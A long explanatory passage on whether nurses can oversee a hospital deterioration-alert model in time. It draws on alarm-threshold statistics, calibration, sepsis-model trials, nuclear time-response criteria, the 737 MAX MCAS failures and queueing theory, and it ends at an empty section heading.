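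## Setting alarm thresholds when the detector is a probabilistic model

A team has to choose the alert threshold before it can record what share of a model's alerts will prove correct. A lower threshold catches more deteriorating patients but also produces more false alerts.

### Working out the share of correct alerts

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the system raises an alert. Specificity is the share of all other patients for whom it does not. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. On the ward, it is 60 in 12,000, or 0.5 percent. These three rates determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

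As a share of all scores, correct alerts equal the sensitivity times the base rate. False alerts equal the share of healthy cases that set off an alert (1 − specificity) times the share of cases that are healthy (1 − base rate). Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the formula:

> positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

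If the hospital chooses a low threshold, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the system finds 48 of the 60 deteriorating patients. It also raises false alerts for 5 percent of the other 11,940 scores, or 597 in total. The table compares this with a higher threshold and counts each of the 60 cases as a separate patient.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
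| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Correct alerts a day | 48 | 36 |
| False alerts a day | 597 | About 119 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.4% | 23% |
| Alerts per ten minutes | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Deteriorating patients missed a day | 12 | 24 |

Because there are 199 scores from healthy patients for every one from a deteriorating patient, a specificity of 95 percent would produce far more false alerts than correct ones. For half the alerts to be correct at 60 percent sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.7 percent.

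The low threshold produces more than four alarms per ten minutes, over twice the rate of two that the process industries consider poor. The high threshold roughly meets their target of one. If the nurse needs three minutes to check each alert, the low threshold creates 32 hours of work a day at a one-person desk. The high threshold creates just under eight hours, but the system misses 24 patients a day instead of 12.

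### Weighing misses against false alerts

Choosing between the two thresholds requires a value judgment as well as statistics. At the low threshold, the detector finds 12 more patients a day but raises about 478 more false alerts, or roughly 40 for each extra patient. A hospital should prefer the low threshold only if it considers missing a patient at least 40 times as bad as a false alert.

Decision theory generalizes this comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is deteriorating, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alert. The system should raise an alert when the expected harm of not alerting, *p* × *M*, exceeds the expected harm of alerting, (1 − *p*) × *F*. That happens when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). The threshold is 1 in 41, or 2.4 percent, if a miss is 40 times as harmful as a false alert, and 10 percent if it is nine times as harmful.

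The harm from misses and false alerts is harder to estimate than the formula implies. The harm from a miss is only what staff would have prevented by acting on an alert, so it is smaller where frequent ward rounds would find the patient soon anyway. A false alert takes a few minutes of the nurse's time and sometimes leads to treatment the patient did not need. It also delays the next alert in the queue, so the six-hundredth false alert of the day does more harm than the sixtieth. Because the formula uses a fixed value for the harm from a false alert, it will set the threshold too low for an overloaded desk.

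A more practical method is to start with the number of alerts that staff can answer, find the threshold that produces that many, and ask whether the hospital can accept the resulting misses. If it cannot, it needs more staff or a better model, because lowering the threshold would only add alerts that nobody has time to check. Where the hospital can adjust the threshold, the provider should supply a table like the one above for several settings, calculated with the hospital's own base rate. Otherwise the hospital will choose a threshold without realizing that it is also deciding how many patients the model will miss.

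### When a score of 0.2 means 20 percent

The decision rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 200 of every 1,000 patients it scores at 0.2 should deteriorate.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUROC unchanged but understate each patient's risk by half.

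A Dutch model for recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, underestimated risk when researchers tested it on patients whose data had not been used to build it. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, two versions of the model ranked 440 patients at a teaching hospital well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but 1.4 to 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted. A hospital that set its threshold by the decision rule would have raised too few alerts.

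A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose it gives 1,000 ward patients a risk score of 0.2, and 200 of them deteriorate. Of the 100 patients with kidney failure in this group, 40 deteriorate, as do 160 of the other 900. The score is accurate on average, but the kidney patients' real risk is 40 percent. If the alert threshold is 0.3, none of these patients triggers an alert, even though the kidney patients' risk is well above the level at which the hospital wanted one.

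The nurse at the desk cannot see whether the score is miscalibrated for a particular group of patients, so the provider has to check by comparing predicted with observed rates of deterioration in each group. To do this, the provider must think of the group and have enough patients in it. If 4 of 20 patients with a given score deteriorate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. A provider with so few cases should tell the hospital that it does not know how reliable the score is for that group.

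### How people respond when most alarms are false

Alarm fatigue in hospitals resembles what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust in a system, and operators then respond to its alarms more slowly and less often.

In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were correct 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half the alarms when half were correct. If the nurse did the same and chose which alerts to answer at random, she would attend to about 4 of the 48 patients found at the low threshold and 8 of the 36 found at the high one. A real nurse would do better because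 she can look at the chart, but the calculation shows how a more sensitive system could help fewer patients.

The effect does not always appear. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds, and the paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined real conflict alerts in American air traffic control in 2009. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded less. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar and have often noticed the conflict before the alert sounds. The nurse at a central desk cannot see her patients, so she probably has more in common with Bliss's participants.

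A provider can calculate how large the effect must be to change its choice of threshold. The high threshold finds 36 patients, three-quarters of the 48 that the low threshold finds. If the nurse acts on 90 percent of correct alerts at the high threshold, she must act on at least 67.5 percent at the low threshold to help as many patients. The provider should measure both rates with its own users.

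Response rates on real wards can be low. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 hospital admissions in which a model raised an alert and staff could decide whether to review treatment. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4 percent of cases. Those patients had fewer cardiac arrests than the rest, but staff had chosen which patients to attend to, so the comparison is weak evidence that the alerts helped.

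### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases at their hospital while raising alerts in 18 percent of stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside evaluations.

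Those results describe the first version, though they are still often used as evidence against hospital AI. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model before using it. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

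| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share correct, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share correct, counting each score, for sepsis within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. MetroHealth had much better specificity than Oregon, yet a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis, because the base rate of sepsis there was less than a third of Oregon's.

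The thresholds differ even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. A provider therefore cannot recommend one threshold for all its customers, even when each has tuned the model.

The last two rows of the table describe the same model at the same thresholds. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can produce dozens of high scores. A salesperson could truthfully quote 26 percent for Oregon, while a nurse alerted to every high score would find that about 2 percent were followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can reduce repeat alerts by silencing them for some hours after a patient's first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, which substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

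The 60 percent sensitivity also overstates the model's performance. The model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there to about 42 percent.

The researchers also checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences apart from those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. But they reported only the AUROC and typical scores for each group, and these don't show whether a given score means the same risk in every group. Such a check might not reveal a problem like the one with the kidney patients in the example above.

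### Trials of alerts on hospital wards

An accurate alert helps patients only if it leads staff to do something useful that they would not have done anyway. Randomised trials can test this, and their results conflict.

The most favourable evidence comes from CONCERN, a system whose model learns from patterns in nurses' records. A trial described in NEJM Journal Watch randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others. A 2026 correction lowered the reported reduction in length of stay from 11 percent to 4 percent. The model draws on signs that nurses are already watching a patient closely, so it may be better at alerting the rest of the team to a nurse's concern than at finding patients nobody is worried about.

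Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined the randomised trials from ordinary wards and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. With the models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, but the plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31 includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Only two trials contributed to that figure. In one of them, the 2026 CoMET trial, clinicians tended to move sicker patients into beds where the model's display was on, which would make the display look worse than it was. Yin and colleagues left CONCERN out of the combined figure because it included intensive care units. The analysis therefore gives little reason to think that alerts are useless, but a provider cannot cite the randomised evidence as a whole to show that they save lives.

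The SCREEN trial tested a simpler alert in five Saudi hospitals, using a rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no learned model. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts at staggered times, in random order. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2 percent of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1 percent without them. After the researchers adjusted for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with alerts. The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, so the lower risk depends heavily on that adjustment.

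Among patients who set off an alert in SCREEN, 81 percent received new antibiotics when staff could see the alert and 72 percent when they could not. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, were also more common with visible alerts (0.6 percent of patients, compared with 0.5 percent). The difference is small, but it suggests that a false alert can harm the patient as well as waste the nurse's time.

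Results look better in studies without randomisation. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, at 11 hospitals. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the hospitals introduced it. The system sent alerts straight to rapid response teams, the specialists who go to patients in sudden decline. The share of high-risk stays in which a team was called rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent. The hospitals also trained staff at the same time, and other care may have improved between the two periods. The researchers credited the whole programme, not the algorithm alone.

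*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first sets off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Among 9,938 patients at one hospital, alerts reduced the risk of an emergency escalation by 10.4 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although it applies mainly to patients near the threshold. The study also counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, whereas the programme at the RWJBarnabas hospitals was meant to work partly by increasing such calls. A provider should decide before a trial whether it expects alerts to lead to more of these calls or fewer.

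### Alarms about the model itself

Article 14(4)(a) mentions "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which seems to suggest a separate set of alarms to warn the nurse when the model may be unreliable. The usual tools are out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the model's training data.

The simplest detectors flag cases where the model's output shows low confidence. Others use a neural network's intermediate values and measure how far a new patient's values are from those of the training patients. A third group uses a separate model trained to reproduce normal data, which is expected to reproduce unfamiliar data poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need to reproduce the scan. It gradually adds noise to the scan and checks whether the scan changes along the same path as normal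 scans. The method beat earlier detectors on twelve sets of medical images.

Detectors work best on inputs that are clearly unlike the training data. On OpenOOD v1.5, a public image benchmark from 2023, the best detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.95 for such images, but only about 0.8 for unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones. Ward patients are more like the harder case, because a patient with a rare disease has the same kinds of measurements as other patients, such as pulse and temperature. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested many uncertainty methods on intensive care records and found that almost none convincingly identified patients from groups the models had not trained on.

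A detector also needs a threshold, and when the cases it looks for are rare, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose 1 percent of the ward's scores, 120 a day, come from unfamiliar patients, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Each day it will correctly flag 96 scores and wrongly flag 594. The nurse would receive 690 more alerts a day, of which 14 percent would be correct, and even a correct alert would mean only that the patient is unusual, since the score might still be right.

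These detectors are more useful for groups of patients. If the system flags forty patients on one ward within an hour, the likely cause is a faulty feed or a laboratory that has changed its units. That alarm has a definite response and can go to a technician instead of the nurse. It covers the "dysfunctions" in Article 14 fairly well, but not "unexpected performance", because nobody can measure a model's performance without learning what happened to the patients.

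*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) states a deeper objection in its title. A nurse wants to know whether a score is wrong, but a detector measures only whether the input is unfamiliar or the model is unsure. The man with early sepsis who scored 0.1 may have had an ordinary pulse, temperature and blood count. Thousands of patients in the training data had similar readings and most of them recovered, so the input would look familiar, the model would be confident, and neither alarm would go off.

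Better calibration would not remove such errors either. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 100 of every 1,000 patients who score 0.1 will deteriorate, and the data the model uses can't distinguish them from the other 900. To find them in time, someone has to go to the bedside and notice, for example, that a patient has become confused.

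## Checking that the overseer has time to intervene

Staff who act on a correct alert may still reach the patient too late, so a provider can't assume that an overseer who can see the problem and override the system is a safeguard. Nuclear regulators don't accept that assumption either. They expect a plant to compare the time people would have to act with the time they would need, and to rely on something else if there is too little.

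### Time available and time required

The fullest account of the method is NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide also known as NUREG-1852. It covers what operators do by hand outside the control room during a fire, such as opening a valve that the fire has caused to close. The time available runs from the first cue that someone must act to the moment when acting would be too late. The time required runs from the same cue and, for an overseer of AI, has four parts:

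- noticing the cue;
- diagnosing what is wrong;
- deciding what to do;
- acting, which includes fetching equipment, getting to the right place and checking that the action worked.

The NRC considers an action feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

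To show feasibility, the plant has a randomly chosen crew perform the action against the clock, with minimum staffing and every tool in its usual place. The plant may not pick from only the most recently trained crews. To show reliability, the plant also needs spare time for whatever the demonstration left out, such as a locked door, smoke, or an operator at the far end of the site when the fire starts. Experts the NRC consulted in 2004 suggested a margin equal to the demonstrated time, so an action taking 15 minutes would need 30 minutes available. The NRC published this margin as an illustration, not a rule.

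Whether doubling is enough depends on how much response times vary. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a formula for the probability that a crew does not respond in time:

> probability of no timely response = 1 − Φ[ln(T ÷ T½) ÷ σ]

Here *T* is the time left for responding after subtracting the time the physical work takes, *T½* is the median response time, σ measures the spread of response times on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *T* is twice the median, about 1 percent of responses come too late when σ is 0.3, and 16 percent when σ is 0.7. A nurse who usually answers within a minute but is sometimes on the telephone for twenty minutes has a large σ, so a margin based on her typical response time would protect patients poorly.

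The American Nuclear Society (ANS) applies a similar test at the design stage. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), or ANSI/ANS-58.8, set the minimum time a design had to give operators before its safety analysis could rely on them to act. This helped designers decide which actions to leave to operators and which to automate. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track time limits. Advisers to the NRC opposed using the 1994 times to settle the regulator's own policy because the technical basis for them was not available for review. The same objection applies to an AI provider that promises "ten seconds to take over" without evidence.

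The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) shows how the comparison can go wrong. The owner of Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey, had changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling system to a new water supply. The new procedure was based on operators having 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small coolant leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could finish in that time if a particular valve also failed. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the timed tests left out the extra steps it would require. The analysis also left out mistakes that operators might plausibly make.

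### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX had the same weakness, and 346 people died in two crashes. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly, and again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

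Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement at once, correct it and, if it continued, disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. On that basis, Boeing rated the failure "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* puts the assumed response at four seconds or less. The US House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes, found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Six internal reports recorded the finding, according to CBS News, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers. It has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

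The simulator tests that supported the rating were also easier than the real failure. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing made the stabiliser move without simulating a failed sensor. A failed sensor would also have triggered the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the tests therefore had one problem to recognise, while those on the accident flights had several at once and had to work out which checklist to do first.

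Three crews faced the failure in service. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected the motor again and flew to the destination adjusting the stabiliser by hand. On the same aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The second crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

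On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the captain began correcting the first movement about 12 seconds after it started. The crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The flight data suggest that they reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In the NRC's terms, recovery was feasible, since one of the three crews managed it, but nobody had shown that it was reliable. The single figure of four seconds also obscured which part of the response would be slow. Both accident crews noticed the nose going down and pulled it back up. They had far more trouble diagnosing the cause and choosing a procedure while other alarms distracted them.

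The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main ones were that manufacturers should consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming how pilots will respond, that the FAA should develop validated methods for testing those assumptions, and that aircraft should direct crews to the most urgent action when several alerts sound together.

Boeing's redesign reduced the need for pilots to respond quickly. When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors, activated only once per event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The rules changed more slowly. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised how manufacturers assess failures, including flight-control failures. The agency also planned to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, as Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For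 Changed Product Rule Update*. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), new 737 MAX aircraft will need further safety enhancements from one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, for which Boeing has proposed an extra angle-of-attack check and a way to silence stall warnings.

The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) listed "representative pilots" among the topics that needed work. A company's test pilots know an aircraft better than most people who will fly it. Similarly, an AI provider's staff know its alert screen better than the nurses who will use it. A provider would repeat Boeing's mistake if it timed its own staff answering one alert in a quiet room.

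### How long an alert waits at the ward desk

Timing a single response also leaves out the time an alert spends waiting behind others, which queueing theory can estimate. Suppose alerts arrive at random and the nurse handles them one at a time. Suppose also that each alert takes six minutes on average, three to check the chart, as before, and three to call the ward and record the result. The nurse can then handle ten alerts an hour. Finally, suppose checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which many checks are short and a few are very long.

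The low threshold produces 27 alerts an hour, which is about 160 minutes of work every hour. The backlog grows by 17 alerts an hour, so about 200 are unopened at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

The high threshold produces 6.5 alerts an hour, which keeps the nurse busy 65 percent of the time. That sounds comfortable, but alerts still queue because they sometimes arrive close together. If λ is the number of alerts an hour, μ the number she can handle and ρ the share of time she is busy (λ ÷ μ), then:

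> average wait before she opens an alert = ρ ÷ (μ − λ) = 0.65 ÷ (10 − 6.5) hours ≈ 11 minutes

The wait grows much faster than the workload:

| Alerts an hour | Time busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 14% |
| 6.5 | 65% | 11 minutes | 27% |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 49% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 70% |
| 27 | All of it | Grows throughout the shift | Nearly all |

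The alarm record suggested earlier gave the nurse five minutes to call the ward. At 6.5 alerts an hour, nearly half the alerts would still be unopened by then. If other telephone calls stretch the average check from six minutes to eight, the average wait rises from 11 minutes to 52. With six-minute checks, a second nurse at the desk would cut the average wait to under a minute. But a hospital that looked only at the share of time the first nurse is busy, 65 percent, might reasonably conclude that one nurse was enough.

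Alerts may also arrive less evenly than the calculation assumes. If the system scores all 500 patients on the hour, six or seven alerts appear together and the last waits half an hour or more. The provider can avoid this by spreading the scoring across the hour.

With these figures, the provider can apply the nuclear industry's test. Suppose clinicians judge that treatment must start within 90 minutes of an alert. On average, the alert waits 11 minutes, the nurse takes 6 to check it and call, a ward nurse takes 15 to complete a set of observations, and a doctor takes 20 to arrive and start treatment. The total is 52 minutes, so the response is feasible. Doubling the total to allow a margin gives 104 minutes, which is too long. With two nurses at the desk, the total falls to about 42 minutes, or 84 with the margin, so the response passes.

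The 90 minutes must also be a conservative figure. The system scores each patient once an hour, so a patient may have been getting worse for most of an hour before the alert appears.

### Why people who mostly watch respond late

The queue calculation assumes that the nurse turns to the next alert as soon as she is free and judges it as well at five in the morning as at the start of her shift. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt such assumptions in her 1983 paper. She observed that designers install automation because they think it will do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

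Someone who takes over must also first work out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of complex plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators have no such time to prepare when a system hands over control because something has gone wrong, and those who rarely practise also lose skill.

Watching without having to intervene is also hard. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images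 missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

These tasks were artificial, and the nurse's work is more varied than that of Mackworth's volunteers. But if a provider asks her to spot wrong scores, she has to find errors rarer than one in a hundred over a twelve-hour shift.

Researchers have measured late responses most thoroughly in drivers of partly automated cars. A 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took back control an average of about three seconds after a request. Individual times vary widely. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without urgency, the drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds. Driving well again can take much longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to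 steer steadily.

Drivers do worse when nothing prompts them. In a 2018 experiment, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object. They were looking at it but expected the car to steer round it. According to the aviation site FlightLogic, the NTSB found over-trust of this kind in two fatal crashes on public roads involving Ford's BlueCruise system, in a conclusion reached in March 2026.

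The nurse is most like Victor's drivers when the system gives a sick patient a low score. She may see a worrying blood pressure on the screen and assume the model has accounted for it. Shorter periods at the desk and a regular task, such as reviewing a sample of low scores, may keep her more alert. The provider should still estimate the time required from the slowest responses in its tests, not the average.

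### When software acts faster than people can check

Control-room methods were designed for physical processes, many of which give operators minutes or hours to respond, but software can do a lot of harm before anyone finishes reading the first alert.

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after an update left old code running on one of its eight servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and staff did not act on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which increased the losses. Forty-five minutes was enough time to press a stop button, but not enough to diagnose the fault while the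 firm was losing about $10 million a minute. Diagnosis would probably take longer if the system used a learned model, which Knight's did not, because there may be no faulty line of code to find.

Stopping a system quickly can be unsafe. A driverless car that halts in the fast lane, for example, may cause a crash. The time needed to intervene therefore runs until the system and everyone who depends on it are safe, which may be long after someone presses the stop button.

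Suppose the provider wants the ward system to order antibiotics by itself whenever it raises an alert. It could use three kinds of protection.

**A delay before the order takes effect** gives the nurse a chance to cancel it. With a delay of ten minutes and 6.5 alerts an hour, 36 percent of the orders would go through before she opened the alert. The provider could instead cancel any order that nobody approves, but patients with sepsis would then wait in the same queue. Delays work best for steps that are irreversible and can be postponed with little harm, such as deleting records.

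**Automatic limits** work without an overseer present. The software could block any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, cap the number of orders per hour and stop ordering when a data feed fails. This is closest to nuclear practice, since the NRC does not let operator action replace automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits. The NRC's 1982 analysis *Item B-17* assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands and trained operators under high stress about once in 100. Those were rough working assumptions about simple, dedicated controls, so a provider could not claim the same reliability for a second learned model that checks the first. Limits also stop only the errors someone foresaw, so they would not block a permitted antibiotic ordered for a patient with no infection.

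**Review afterwards** can catch that error. A pharmacist who checks the night's orders each morning can stop an unnecessary course of treatment and may notice that the system over-prescribes for one group of patients. The check comes too late for a patient who had a severe reaction at midnight. Review protects against reversible harm and repeated errors, but not against the first serious error.

The provider could use limits to block the most dangerous orders and review to find the errors that get past the limits. A delay would add little unless the hospital had enough staff to open alerts before the delay ended.

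### When not to count human intervention as a safeguard

Nuclear practice supports a strict rule. Plant staff should not rely on a manual action until they have demonstrated it, and if the demonstration fails they must change the action or protect the plant in some other way. By the same standard, an AI provider should give human intervention no credit in its risk analysis if any of these is true:

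- Nothing tells the overseer that the system has made an error, as with the man whose early sepsis scored 0.1.
- The time required, with a margin for slow responses and queues, exceeds the time available.
- Nobody has tested the response with ordinary users, normal staffing and the other alarms and interruptions they would face.
- The overseer has no action that leads to a safe state.
- A single slip by the overseer would be enough to cause serious harm. ANSI/ANS-58.8 rules out relying on an operator where one such error would take the plant beyond its design requirements.

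The provider must still comply with Article 14 even if its risk assessment does not count on human intervention, and the draft European standard on human oversight has headings for both reaction time and infeasible intervention. The nurse should still have her override, because she may sometimes be in time. But the provider must show that the remaining risk is acceptable without relying on the override. If the provider cannot show this, it must slow the system down, stop it from acting alone or withdraw it from that use.

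## Testing with overseers whether oversight works

A provider that holds human oversight to the nuclear standard must show that nurses catch the ward system's errors. Medical device makers and nuclear plants both have established ways to test a design on the people who will use it. These tests are good at finding interface faults, but they were not designed to measure how often people accept a wrong output. A provider whose model will always make some errors needs that figure.

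### Formative and summative evaluation

IEC 62366-1 calls for two kinds of test. The manufacturer runs formative evaluations during development, trying out sketches and prototypes on users to find and fix problems. It then runs a summative evaluation of the finished interface to show that people can use it safely. The FDA calls summative evaluation human factors validation, and its 2016 guidance explains how to run both kinds of test.

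Formative tests can be small and informal. In a cognitive walk-through, a tester leads a nurse through the alert screen and asks her to say what she is thinking. In simulated use, she works on her own with invented patients. Company employees may take part, although they may know the product too well to be typical. The ward system's provider could learn in an afternoon that nurses read 0.8 as a probability, and change the display while that is still easy. A manufacturer that skips this stage will probably find such faults in the final test, and then have to fix them and test again.

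The rules for the final test are stricter. Participants must represent the real users, and the manufacturer's employees are excluded except in rare cases. Participants perform every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The interface, labels and training must be the final versions, and the conditions must be realistic, with dim light, competing alarms or interruptions if the ward has them. Because people forget what they learn, the test must take place between an hour and several days after training. Participants may consult the manual, but nobody tells them to. The FDA also rules out asking participants to think aloud at this stage, because nurses don't do so at work.

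Testers record use errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm, then interview each participant to find out why these happened. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people testing an infusion pump start to flush the tubing while it is still connected to the patient. The observers cannot tell why. In the interviews, all three say the options on the screen confused them, and so do two participants who made no error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in the next test.

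The FDA gives more weight to causes like this than to the number of errors. It describes validation as mainly qualitative and sets no acceptable error rate. A manufacturer that finds a serious use error needs new test data showing that its remedy works, and a promise of more training, a clearer manual or a fix in the next version is not enough.

Sometimes no remedy is available. In another FDA example, people testing a blood glucose meter read the warning but still skip the disinfectant wipe, some of them because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because changing the meter would probably not help. A provider could not use this reasoning to excuse nurses who accept scores without checking them, because a better display might still help them.

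### Validation with a whole crew

Under NUREG-0711, complete nuclear plant crews run a full-scale simulator of the control room with its final displays, alarms and procedures, in a test the NRC calls integrated system validation. The simulator must look like the real control room, show the same data and respond at the same speed. Some crews have only the minimum number of staff. The scenarios include routine operation, accidents, and failures of the displays and automation. The NRC warns applicants not to favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or bound to go well.

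Evaluators check whether the plant stayed within its limits and whether the crew completed its tasks. They also measure workload and situation awareness. The applicant decides in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the result.

On the ward, the crew would be the desk nurse, a ward nurse, a doctor and a technician. If the provider tests the desk nurse alone, the test ends when she picks up the telephone. A team test might show that a ward nurse who hears only "high score, bed 12" finishes her medication round before responding. It might also show what happens when a data feed fails while everyone is busy with an urgent patient. But each run needs four people and produces one result, so team tests are better for discovering how a response fails than for estimating how often it does.

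### What fifteen participants can show

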